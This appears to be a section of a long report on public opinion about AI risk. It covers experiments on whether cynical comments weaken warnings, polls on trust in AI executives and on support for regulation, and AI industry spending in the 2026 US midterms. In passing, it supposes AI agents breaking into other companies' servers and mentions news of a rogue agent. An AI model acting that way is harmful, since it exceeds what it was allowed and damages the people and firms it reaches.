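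*Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tested how comments affect opinion about climate change among 393 Americans. Participants read a blog post that either accepted or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten civil comments that either all supported or all opposed the post. They then estimated how many of every 100 readers would support it. For the scientific post, the average estimate was 65 among people who saw supporting comments and 48 among those who saw opposing ones. Participants' own support for the post also differed, averaging 3.44 on a five-point scale with supporting comments and 3.05 with opposing ones. The results for the contrarian post were almost the same.

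The comments barely changed belief in climate change itself, which averaged 3.41 after the scientific post with friendly comments and 3.40 with hostile ones. Lewandowsky and colleagues still argue that the comments had an indirect effect, because people who thought other readers accepted the science were more likely to accept it themselves. They estimate from a statistical model that hostile comments lower acceptance by 0.13 points, and they warn that this could sway many undecided readers of a popular blog.

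The averages give little support to that warning. The researchers randomly assigned the comments, but not people's guesses about other readers. People often assume that others think as they do, so their own belief in climate change may have shaped their guesses, rather than the reverse. The comments did have a direct effect among the 183 participants who spent a plausible amount of time reading them. But those participants had in effect selected themselves, and many YouTube viewers will only glance at the comments.

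Lewandowsky and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on topics about which people have weaker views. Dismissive comments under a post about skin cancer made readers less inclined to get screened, and dissenting comments under a post about violent video games reduced agreement among readers with no stake in the topic. Comments may therefore have the most effect on people who haven't made up their minds, which could include many viewers hearing about loss of control of AI for the first time.

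### Comments as arguments

Comments can also give viewers an objection they hadn't thought of. Someone who reads that language models only predict the next word might find the warning less convincing, even if she knows that only one person in a thousand wrote anything like it.

Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, compared different objections to scientific studies. They showed 144 people in Germany, mostly students, screenshots of Facebook posts about studies of vaccines, homeopathy, genetically modified food and crime by refugees. Under each post, one comment rejected the study, saying the researchers were incompetent, they had a financial or political motive, their methods were wrong, or the subject was too complex for a simple conclusion. Participants agreed most with the comments about complexity and least with those about incompetence, but the kind of comment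 made no difference to how credible they found the claim.

A second experiment, with 160 people, presented the commenters as scientists with "Dr." before their names. This time, complexity comments reduced the claim's credibility more than incompetence comments did. Participants seem to have found the same unsupported assertion more persuasive when it came from an apparent expert. Most people who comment on YouTube have no visible credentials, so their objections may be less persuasive.

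The experiment that most resembled watching YouTube found even less effect. In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025) had adults watch four minutes of a German YouTuber who claimed that medical science rests on lies told for money and power. The video came with no comments, factual rebuttals, personal attacks on the YouTuber, or a mix of rebuttals and attacks. A control group watched a video unrelated to science. There were 470 participants, a little over 90 in each group.

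Participants tended to find the factual comments the most informative and trustworthy, but no type of comment changed the video's effect on their attitudes to science. Most of them already thought highly of science and disliked the video, so there was little for the critical comments to correct. The experiment also had too few participants to detect small effects.

### Comments about motives

The typical cynical comment offers a motive instead of an argument. *Controversy matters* explains why this might work. People tend to ask why someone is telling them something, and they use the answer to judge the speaker's character. A comment that the speaker is after money gives viewers an answer, which may lead them to trust the speaker less and, in turn, to believe the warning less.

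Experiments support the first step much better than the second. Gierth and Bromme showed participants hostile comments, some of which attacked researchers' motives, for example by claiming that many of them got grants from the pharmaceutical industry. In both experiments, participants rated the researchers' integrity lowest after reading comments about motives, although the difference was statistically significant against only one other kind of comment each time. Participants' agreement with the scientific claim didn't depend on which kind of comment they saw. But because every participant saw a hostile comment, the experiments can't show whether hostile comments in general reduced belief in the claim.

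In *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder showed 1,246 Germans social media posts by invented scientists, either alone or with comments that mocked the scientist's looks or asked which fake university had awarded the degree. Trust in these scientists was lower among participants who saw the comments, at 3.39 on a five-point scale compared with 3.65 among those who did not. The comments did not change trust in scientists in general, which was about 3.7, or agreement with a claim about carbon dioxide and nutrition that participants later learned one of the scientists had made.

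If people react to AI videos in the same way, an attack on one paid presenter would not make viewers distrust other presenters, including those who take no money. But the study used crude insults, and a comment such as "They're all paid" might spread distrust more easily because it accuses everyone. The claim about nutrition also came later in the questionnaire, away from the insults, whereas a YouTube viewer sees the warning and the accusation on the same page.

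Viewers may also judge the person making an accusation. In a 170-person experiment by Graf, Erba and Harn, *The Role of Civility and Anonymity on Perceptions of Online Comments*, participants trusted the information in rude comments less than in polite ones. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people trusted a scientist slightly more if the person disagreeing had a vested interest, but only participants who knew more about science reacted to that interest. Many viewers may not care if they learn that a critic of AI warnings owns shares in a chip company.

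### Who gives the warning, and what they earn

An accusation of greed in a comment differs from a stated fact about a speaker's income. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American students unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Sometimes they added a second sentence, for example that the scientist who made the claim had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years.

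Learning about a financial interest like this made students 0.59 points less favourable to the claim on a six-point scale. Learning of a flaw in the research, such as a missing control group, lowered their ratings by 0.63 points, which was not significantly different. A degree from a university with low standards made almost no difference. Students therefore gave pay nearly as much weight as bad evidence, although a paid consultant can be right and a study without a control group can't show that the powder prevents cancer.

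Barnes and colleagues found an effect on belief, while Gierth and Bromme found no difference between kinds of comment. The most likely reasons are that Barnes and colleagues presented the payment as a fact rather than a stranger's opinion, and chose subjects nobody had a view on. Gierth and Bromme's participants already had opinions on vaccines and refugees, and those opinions predicted their answers better than anything in the comments. A caption under an AI executive's name giving the value of his shares might therefore reduce belief in his warning more than a large number of comments about greed would.

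But the foot-powder scientist was praising the product of the company that paid him, while an AI executive who warns of extinction is, at least on the surface, criticising his own product. Viewers will see his shares as a reason to exaggerate only if they believe that making AI sound dangerous helps to sell it. Those who don't believe that might even find him more convincing, as they might a tobacco executive who said that cigarettes kill.

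Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing this with AI. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each one of four texts at random: one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor; one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who describes a dramatic near future; an old essay by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible, but none of the texts significantly changed what they believed. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have detected only a large change. The texts also made different arguments, so readers may have found Russell's more plausible for reasons unrelated to who he is.

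To isolate the speaker's effect, an experiment has to keep the words the same and change the name. The speaker probably matters. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, which combined 18 experiments with 14,188 participants, found that information about a source affected credibility more than signs of other users' approval did. This doesn't show that people would trust a company head less than a professor on AI, because the company head may also seem to know more.

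### How to test cynical comments under an AI video

A good test would show participants the same short video, in which an unfamiliar speaker warns that people could lose control of AI. The caption would introduce the speaker as the head of an AI company, a university scientist with no investments in AI, or a former employee who gave up shares to speak out. The ten comments beneath the video would all discuss the lighting and sound, all accuse the speaker of wanting money, or all politely dispute the argument. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of the nine combinations of caption and comments, and afterwards tell everyone that both were invented.

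A week before watching the video, participants would say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much they trust AI companies. After the video they would answer again, rate the speaker and a different AI researcher, and guess what share of viewers agreed with the warning. Another survey two weeks later would show whether any change had lasted. The researchers could add questions about regulation, since a comment might affect what people want governments to do without changing their fear of AI.

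An extra group would help to explain how the comments affect opinion. Its members would see the accusations of greed along with a note that only one in ten of a random sample of viewers agreed. The note should remove most of the comments' effect if they work mainly by suggesting what most people think, but much less of it if they work by making the speaker look greedy.

The experiment would have to be large. The insults that Egelhofer and colleagues tested lowered trust by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers would need about 155 people for each set of comments to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Effects on belief have been much smaller. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 1,570 people per set, or about 4,700 in total, not counting the extra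 group.

Experiments should also let people scroll past the comments and count everyone in the results. Egelhofer and colleagues excluded 1,645 people who failed an attention test, more than the 1,246 they kept. Excluding them is a sensible way to find out how comments affect people who read them, but it will overstate the effect on an audience in which most people don't read them.

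## Trust in AI company leaders and support for regulation

In experiments, attacks on a speaker lowered trust in that speaker more than they lowered belief in the message. Trust in the leaders of AI companies is already low. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% of American adults had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down, and 9% opposed it.

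Distrust of AI company leaders can't be the only reason Americans support safety standards. Since 74% distrust the leaders and 86% support the standards, at least 60% must do both. But even if everyone who distrusts the leaders supports the standards, another 12% of Americans must support them too. Those people would have to come from the 26% who had some trust in the leaders or gave no answer, and they would make up nearly half of that group.

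The wording also helps explain why support is so high. The question included a drawback, slower development, which makes the 86% more impressive than if it had included only benefits. But it left out who would set the standards and what they would require of companies. Quinnipiac's question about "guardrails" was even vaguer, and 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to have some. An executive who wants a voluntary code and a campaigner who wants a ban could both have given that answer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published a day earlier, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails. Some people evidently want guardrails but not stricter ones, or don't choose candidates on that basis.

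Anthropic's survey of about 52,000 people found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. The result is awkward for an AI company to publish, but it helps Anthropic's case when it asks governments for regulation. The question also sets a high bar, because someone could think a company is honest and still not want it to make decisions that affect everyone.

AI companies are unpopular, but not uniquely so. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons weren't fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular in Britain. In the United States, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes an April survey that let people pick up to three industries with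 too much influence over politics. 34% picked technology and AI companies, and 40% picked oil and gas companies. Some of the distrust of AI companies is therefore probably distrust of big business in general, and would exist whatever AI executives said about extinction.

### Companies, named leaders and billionaires

A commenter who writes "they just want your money" might mean a company, one man or the very rich as a class. Pollsters have asked fairly often about companies and individual leaders, but much less about billionaires as a class.

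Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people in battleground congressional districts about AI companies and, in national surveys, asked about several technology billionaires. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) described a CNBC poll that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine executives and investors to act responsibly on AI.

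| Subject | Survey | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 24% trust | 74% little or no trust |
| AI companies | Navigator Research, battleground districts, July 2026 | 23% favourable | 65% unfavourable |
| Elon Musk | Navigator Research, July 2025 | 31% favourable | 56% unfavourable |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Navigator Research, December 2025 | 31% favourable | 52% unfavourable |
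| Jeff Bezos | Navigator Research, February 2025 | 26% favourable | 46% unfavourable |
| Peter Thiel | Navigator Research, June 2026 | 8% favourable | 23% unfavourable |

The figures in the table date from February 2025 to September 2026, so they can't show which of these people is the least popular now. An unfavourable opinion also doesn't necessarily reflect distrust over AI. Someone could dislike Musk for his heavy spending on politics, Zuckerberg for Facebook and Bezos for Amazon without having thought about who should control AI.

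The CNBC poll avoids this problem by asking specifically about AI. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, did worst, with 81% saying they didn't trust him. Thiel followed with 79%, Zuckerberg with 71%, Musk with 70% and Sam Altman with 69%. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did best, but only 35% trusted him. Altman did about as badly as Musk, though Musk has made far more political enemies. Thiel's result is more surprising, because 69% of Americans in Navigator's June survey gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion of him. Many of the young adults who said they didn't trust him probably knew little about him, and seem to have been judging the kind of person he is.

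"Trust" can also mean several things. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from November, asked about the leaders of major AI companies "in general", which covers honesty, competence and good intentions. CNBC asked only whether people would act responsibly. A woman who believes Altman's warnings but thinks he is racing ahead anyway would say she doesn't trust him to act responsibly. Aric Floyd's video makes the same complaint about Musk. Quinnipiac's 74% therefore doesn't measure the share of Americans who think the warnings are a sales pitch. When Politico's pollsters asked about that directly in September, 26% called the warnings a marketing stunt.

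Navigator's battleground survey comes closest to measuring attitudes to the rich as a class. In it, 65% agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics, while 22% agreed with a more positive statement. But the first statement makes several accusations at once, and someone who accepted only one of them might still have chosen it over the positive one. Campaigners test statements like this to find out which messages work, and the result is better evidence of that than of what people would say in their own words.

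In Navigator's focus groups, people who complained about billionaires talked mainly about tax. A woman in New Hampshire named Bezos, Musk and Zuckerberg and said they "should be taxed more, period". Higher taxes are a coherent response to great wealth, but they wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's servers. Resentment of the rich could raise support for taxing AI companies without raising support for testing their models. None of these surveys compares people who resent billionaires with people who don't, so they can't show whether resentment increases support for AI regulation.

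Distrust of AI executives may not always lead to support for regulation. In the CNBC poll, only 40% of the young adults said the US government should regulate AI, although far more distrusted every executive named above. But Wilkins doesn't report the other answer options. If they included an international body or new rules for schools, the 40% wouldn't be directly comparable to Quinnipiac's 86%.

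### Why people might want rules from a corrupt government

People who expect both companies and officials to cheat often want more regulation, though some may give up on it. *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), an economics paper by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, explains why people in countries with bad governments ask for more government.

In their model, some people are civic, which roughly means honest, and others aren't. Anyone can start a business that produces between 0 and 1 units of output. A business with a dishonest owner also harms everybody else, for example by polluting, and the harm outweighs anything it could produce. People vote either to let anyone open a business or to have officials decide who can. The officials come from the same population as the owners, so a country with many dishonest owners also has many dishonest officials.

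An honest official can't tell which applicants are honest, so he turns them all away to be safe, while a dishonest official lets in anyone who pays a bribe. The most profitable bribe is half a unit, because a higher one would drive away too many applicants. Honest owners refuse to pay, so the only businesses that open belong to dishonest owners productive enough to afford the bribe.

Aghion and colleagues write, "Government is bad, but business is worse." To see how corrupt regulation can still help, suppose that everyone in a country is dishonest, including every official, and that each business does 2 units of harm. Without rules, everybody opens a business. The average business produces 0.5 units, so the country loses 1.5 units per person. With rules, officials demand a bribe to let a business open, and the less productive half of the owners can't afford it. The other half produce 0.75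 units each on average, and the loss falls to about 0.6 units per person. People are better off with the rules even though the officials are corrupt.

If nine people in ten are honest, letting everyone open a business instead produces a gain of 0.3 units per person, while regulation would stop almost all business and produce nothing. With these numbers, regulation becomes worthwhile once more than about 27% of people are dishonest. The model therefore predicts that people will want more regulation as they trust business less, even if they trust officials no more than they trust business.

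Aghion and colleagues checked this prediction against the World Values Survey. People in rich and formerly communist countries placed themselves on a ten-point scale, from wanting individuals to provide for themselves to wanting the government to take more responsibility. Those with no confidence in major companies were 0.2 points closer to the government end than other people in the same country of similar age, education and income. That difference is small, but distrust of civil servants made no measurable difference (0.03 points). If people who distrust officials usually wanted government to take less responsibility, they should have been clearly closer to the individual end.

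Across 57 countries, differences in how much people distrust one another accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. This pattern didn't hold among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues call their evidence on what people want "consistent with, if not proving" the idea that distrust leads to regulation. They also argue that heavy regulation creates distrust, because people who expect to deal with corrupt officials learn to be corrupt. If both are true, we can't tell which came first in a country with many rules and little trust.

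The survey question was about whether the state should provide for people, which is quite different from whether it should inspect AI models. The model also assumes that every dishonest business does the same amount of harm, so a bribe that keeps out half the businesses prevents half the harm. AI may be different, because the companies that can best afford lobbyists are also building the most powerful systems. If the owners who could pay caused all the harm, corrupt officials would prevent none of it, and the country would simply lose the output of the small, harmless businesses they kept out. People who warn of regulatory capture fear this outcome. Cynics who give up on AI regulation may be right to guess that the businesses able to pay are the ones doing the harm, but their conclusion depends on that guess, because corruption alone doesn't make rules useless.

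### Two surveys with different answers

Two studies have looked directly at whether people who trust the companies want less regulation of AI. One found that they do and the other found no clear link.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. To measure trust in the industry, they averaged answers to questions about whether people trusted AI companies, trusted the makers of language models to put safety before profits, and trusted developers to control all current and future versions of an AI. They measured support for slowing AI down with three statements about campaigns and government regulation. Three more statements covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres big enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

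People who trusted the industry 1.8 points more on a seven-point scale (one standard deviation) were, on average, about 0.4 points less supportive of slowing AI down, also on a seven-point scale (0.27 standard deviations). The comparison is between people alike in age, sex, income, education, race, politics, contact with AI, and trust in government and in AI systems themselves. For bans, the difference was only about 0.2 points (0.11 standard deviations).

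Bullock and colleagues also compared people who saw the same amount of risk in AI, based on statements about extinction and about harm to themselves, other Americans and future generations. The link between trust and support for a slowdown shrank by about half, to 0.14 standard deviations, and the link between trust and support for bans disappeared. Perceived risk had a much stronger link with support for both, at 0.49 standard deviations for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans.

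The link may have shrunk for either of two reasons. Perhaps people who distrust AI companies come to see AI as more dangerous, and want to slow it down for that reason. Then comparing only people with equal fears removes part of the effect of distrust, and 0.27 is the better estimate. Or perhaps something else, such as a news story about a rogue agent, makes people afraid, and the fear makes them both distrust the companies and want a slowdown. Then 0.27 is too high, because it includes some of the effect of fear. A survey that asks everyone once can't separate these explanations, and Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test what causes what. Their measure of trust also overlaps with fear, because someone who doubts that developers can control every future AI is expressing a belief about the danger of AI as well as about the companies.

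Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Americans averaged 5.40.

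People with high confidence in technology companies agreed slightly more than people with low confidence, by 0.13 points, after adjustment for country, age, income, perceived risk and other factors. The plausible range for the true difference is about −0.02 to +0.29. Since this includes zero, Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that trust in technology firms had no significant link with support for regulation. When they only distinguished people who agreed from everyone else, the link was significant, and people who trusted technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing. Neither result is evidence that distrust makes people more likely to agree.

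| | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,099 Americans | 14,239 people in seven countries |
| Date | May–July 2023 | December 2025 |
| Trust in | AI companies and developers | Technology companies in general |
| Rules | Slowing AI down; banning some advanced AI | Whether "AI requires regulation" |
| Correlation of trust with support | −0.41 for a slowdown, −0.26 for bans | 0.04 |
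| Correlation of perceived risk with support | 0.60 for a slowdown, 0.64 for bans | 0.11 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Even the smaller of the two American estimates, applied to the seven-country survey, would put people with high trust at least 0.2 points below people with low trust, well outside the plausible range. The adjustments can't explain it either, because the two studies' correlations (where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one) were already far apart before any adjustment.

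The most likely reason is that the surveys asked different questions about rules. Someone who admires OpenAI can easily agree that AI requires regulation, since Altman told a Senate committee much the same thing in 2023. It is harder for them to support a ban on AI smarter than humans, because OpenAI is trying to build it. The bottom row of the table also supports this explanation. In the American survey, people who saw more risk in AI were much more in favor of slowing it down. In the seven-country survey, perceived risk was only weakly related to whether people thought AI requires regulation. If perceived risk hardly affects the answer, distrust of the companies probably won't affect it much either.

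The questions about trust also differed. People asked about "technology companies" could have been thinking of the maker of their phone, while Bullock and colleagues asked specifically about AI developers and safety. The mix of countries may matter too, because confidence in companies could mean something different in China than in Germany. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated the link between trust and support for regulation across all seven countries together, so a link among Americans might not show up in the average.

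The time between the surveys may also have made a difference. The American survey began in the month of the extinction statement, when AI regulation was a new subject for most people. By the end of 2025, the idea that AI needs some rules may have become so ordinary that both trusting and distrustful people shared it. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face breach and the insiders' warnings of September 2026.

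Answering habits could have hidden a link between trust and support for regulation in the larger survey. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which makes them look both trusting and keen on regulation. The American survey partly guarded against this by including a statement against regulation, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg used a single statement in favour. About 39% of their respondents also failed a demanding attention check. Excluding these people barely changed the results of the choice experiment, but Lundgren and Tallberg didn't report whether it affected the link with trust.

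The studies suggest that distrust of AI companies is more closely tied to support for strict measures than to support for regulation in general. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards falls between the two because it mentions slower development but not a ban. Pollsters who ask about both trust and rules could publish how answers differ between people who trust the companies and people who don't. To test whether distrust causes the difference, researchers would have to show randomly chosen people something that changes their trust, such as a company's broken promise, and then ask all participants about both mild and strict rules.

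### Whom people want as the regulator

Bullock and colleagues found that Americans with one standard deviation more trust in government were 0.23 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI down and 0.20 more supportive of bans. These links appear only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and AI systems. On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown, because people who trust the government also tend to trust the companies, and people who trust the companies tend to be less supportive of a slowdown.

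Their measure of trust in government included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and can do so effectively. When they used only the question about trust itself, both links fell to 0.09. People's support for rules may therefore depend less on whether they like the government than on whether they think its rules would work. This fits the economists' model less well than it fits the cynic's claim that nothing can restrain the companies. But distrust of government seems to weaken support for strict rules only modestly, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and the view that AI requires regulation.

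Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a choice experiment to find out what kind of regulation people want. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied randomly in their aim (protecting people from harm or promoting innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and where the rules would apply (nationally or internationally).

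Across the seven countries, a proposal's chance of winning rose by 12.5 percentage points if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. It rose by only 2.9 points if governments rather than technology firms wrote the rules, and by the same amount if the rules were international. Among Americans, the increase was 16.8 points for safety and 2.8 for government authorship. These figures imply that in the United States, a national safety rule written by technology firms would win about 57% of its contests, and a national innovation rule written by the government would win 43%.

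The government's narrow lead over technology firms is surprising, given how few Americans trust AI executives. The most likely explanation is that many Americans don't trust the government either. The Pew Research Center has found low confidence in both, and Navigator Research reports that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

Even the small preference for governments may be less reliable than it seems. Compared with the first topic people saw, it was about 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. By a rough calculation, it was below one point in the first topic, before people had practiced the task. The preference for safety didn't vary with topic order in this way.

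Trust did affect whom people chose. Those with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government rules, while those with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker one but still leaned slightly towards the government. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so they need repeating, but the pattern makes sense because people can agree that AI needs rules, whatever they think of the companies, and still disagree about whether the companies should write them.

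Preferences about who should write the rules also varied by country. In China, government authorship added more than 10 points, far more than anywhere else, while safety added only about one. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to companies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Across all seven countries, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured government authorship almost 9 points more than people with none of these, and cared less about safety by about the same amount. Legislators who mostly meet people like themselves could easily overestimate how much voters care about who writes the rules.

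The experiment offered only governments and technology firms, which left people who distrust both without a good answer. Heidy Khlaaf's proposal for auditors not chosen by the companies might suit them better. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about "independent" safety standards, and some people may have supported them because of that word but would have opposed the same standards if Congress or the companies wrote them. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting a sample into thirds and asking one group about standards written by Congress, another about standards written by the industry, and the third about standards written by outside experts.

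## Distrust of AI companies in the 2026 US elections

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI and few trusted the people who run AI companies. These executives and their companies' investors spent tens of millions of dollars on that year's congressional elections, some hoping for lighter rules and others for tougher ones. Eighteen days before the vote, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Many of the bill's harshest critics were campaigners for AI regulation.

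### Leading the Future and its opponents

Leading the Future, the super PAC whose offshoot pays influencers to talk about China, started in August 2025. It supports a single federal law on AI that would override stricter state laws. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also donated. The network can reward friendly candidates in either party because it has one sister committee that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

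The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Half went to supporting Republicans and 28% to supporting Democrats. Almost all the rest, $8.2 million, paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York. Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, received the most support, $5.2 million. Spending on the other 48 races averaged about $500,000 per race.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to a sister nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. The company stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, though a large gift for one purpose can free other donors' money for another.

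*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the industry side's spending at $27.9 million by 6 November, compared with $44.4 million for groups that want AI to be safer or want to rein in the companies. The industry would still have spent less if Citation Needed's higher figure for Leading the Future were used. But some of the other side's money came from people who had grown rich from AI, so voters who distrusted AI money in general had reason to be wary of both sides.

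### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Bores, a former computer engineer, wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the most powerful AI models, as a member of the New York State Assembly. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that his legislation had angered Leading the Future, which had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June. The group said it supported regulating AI but thought Congress should take the lead.

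Bores's past job at Palantir was also awkward for a candidate running against tech money. He said he quit during Trump's first term because of the company's work on immigration enforcement. Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was now helping to fund the campaign against him.

Bores made the spending a campaign issue, warning that it would scare other legislators away from regulating AI. He quickly became known across the country as an underdog fighting huge sums of tech money. On the day of the vote, The New Republic ran an article headed *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat* (Janssen, 2026). But by then, groups that Anthropic partly funded had spent more than $10 million to help Bores, and Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

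Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million. If Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that, Public First's side spent about $13 million, and considerably more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, in what CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) called a crowded race. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, also ran. With so many candidates and local loyalties involved, the result can't show whether Manhattan Democrats cared about AI or whether the attacks made Bores lose.

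Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York, but its spending there may have hurt it elsewhere. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Losing candidates often say such things, but the AI super PACs did become much more timid. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

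The caution could also have been planned from the start, since donors often back safe candidates to make friends in the next Congress. Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash, so it wasn't short of money. The network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future didn't respond to Sledge's request for comment.

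### What voters wanted just before the election

The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans in October. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reported that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% thought the same about data centres. Among Republicans the figures were 68% and 69%. Even among daily AI users, 73% wanted more regulation.

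In the same survey, 71% said they didn't trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for society in developing data centres, and 59% distrusted the national government on the issue. If 59% distrust the government and 78% think it regulates data centres too little, then at least 37% of Americans want more regulation from a government they don't trust, much as the economists' model of corrupt officials and worse businesses predicts.

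The university's researchers call distrust of big technology companies a "key predictor" of wanting regulation, though higher electricity bills could cause both.

### What the November result meant

Democrats won both chambers of Congress easily. The law firm WilmerHale counted 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, in its advice to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The bet was on Graham, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) notes that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered in the general election, while pro-safety groups "won big". Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups that Gage classes as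 AI populists, opposed 11 candidates between them, all of whom lost.

Records like these can overstate a group's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, won about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A perfect record of defeating opponents can mislead too, because a group that picked vulnerable Republicans in a Democratic landslide would have done very well even if nobody had seen its advertisements. Graham might also have lost without AI investors' involvement, since Democrats took Senate seats in Kansas and Texas as well.

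In an earlier count, published in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But about two-thirds of the two industries' money came from crypto, so the count is weak evidence about AI.

The larger disagreement is over whether AI changed how people voted. Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim wrote that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

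Both can be right, because a lifelong Democrat who hates a nearby data centre can honestly call it a major factor and still vote as she would have anyway. To find out whether AI changed votes, a pollster would have to ask people how they planned to vote before the issue came up, or compare similar districts in which only some candidates campaigned on it.

The ballot measures are much clearer, because people voted only on data centres. The industry lost 40 of the 41 local measures that Gage counted across ten states. Opponents in these places had organised well enough to get a vote, so the places aren't typical of the country, but losing nearly all of the measures is still striking. As in the polls, though, people can oppose data centres without fearing AI.

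The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January. It predicts that Democrats will use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how government agencies have handled AI. It also expects closer scrutiny of how companies test their models, and possibly of their donations to the White House ballroom. The firm has a reason to make such scrutiny sound likely, because companies under investigation pay for its help, but the Democratic majorities do make the prediction more plausible.

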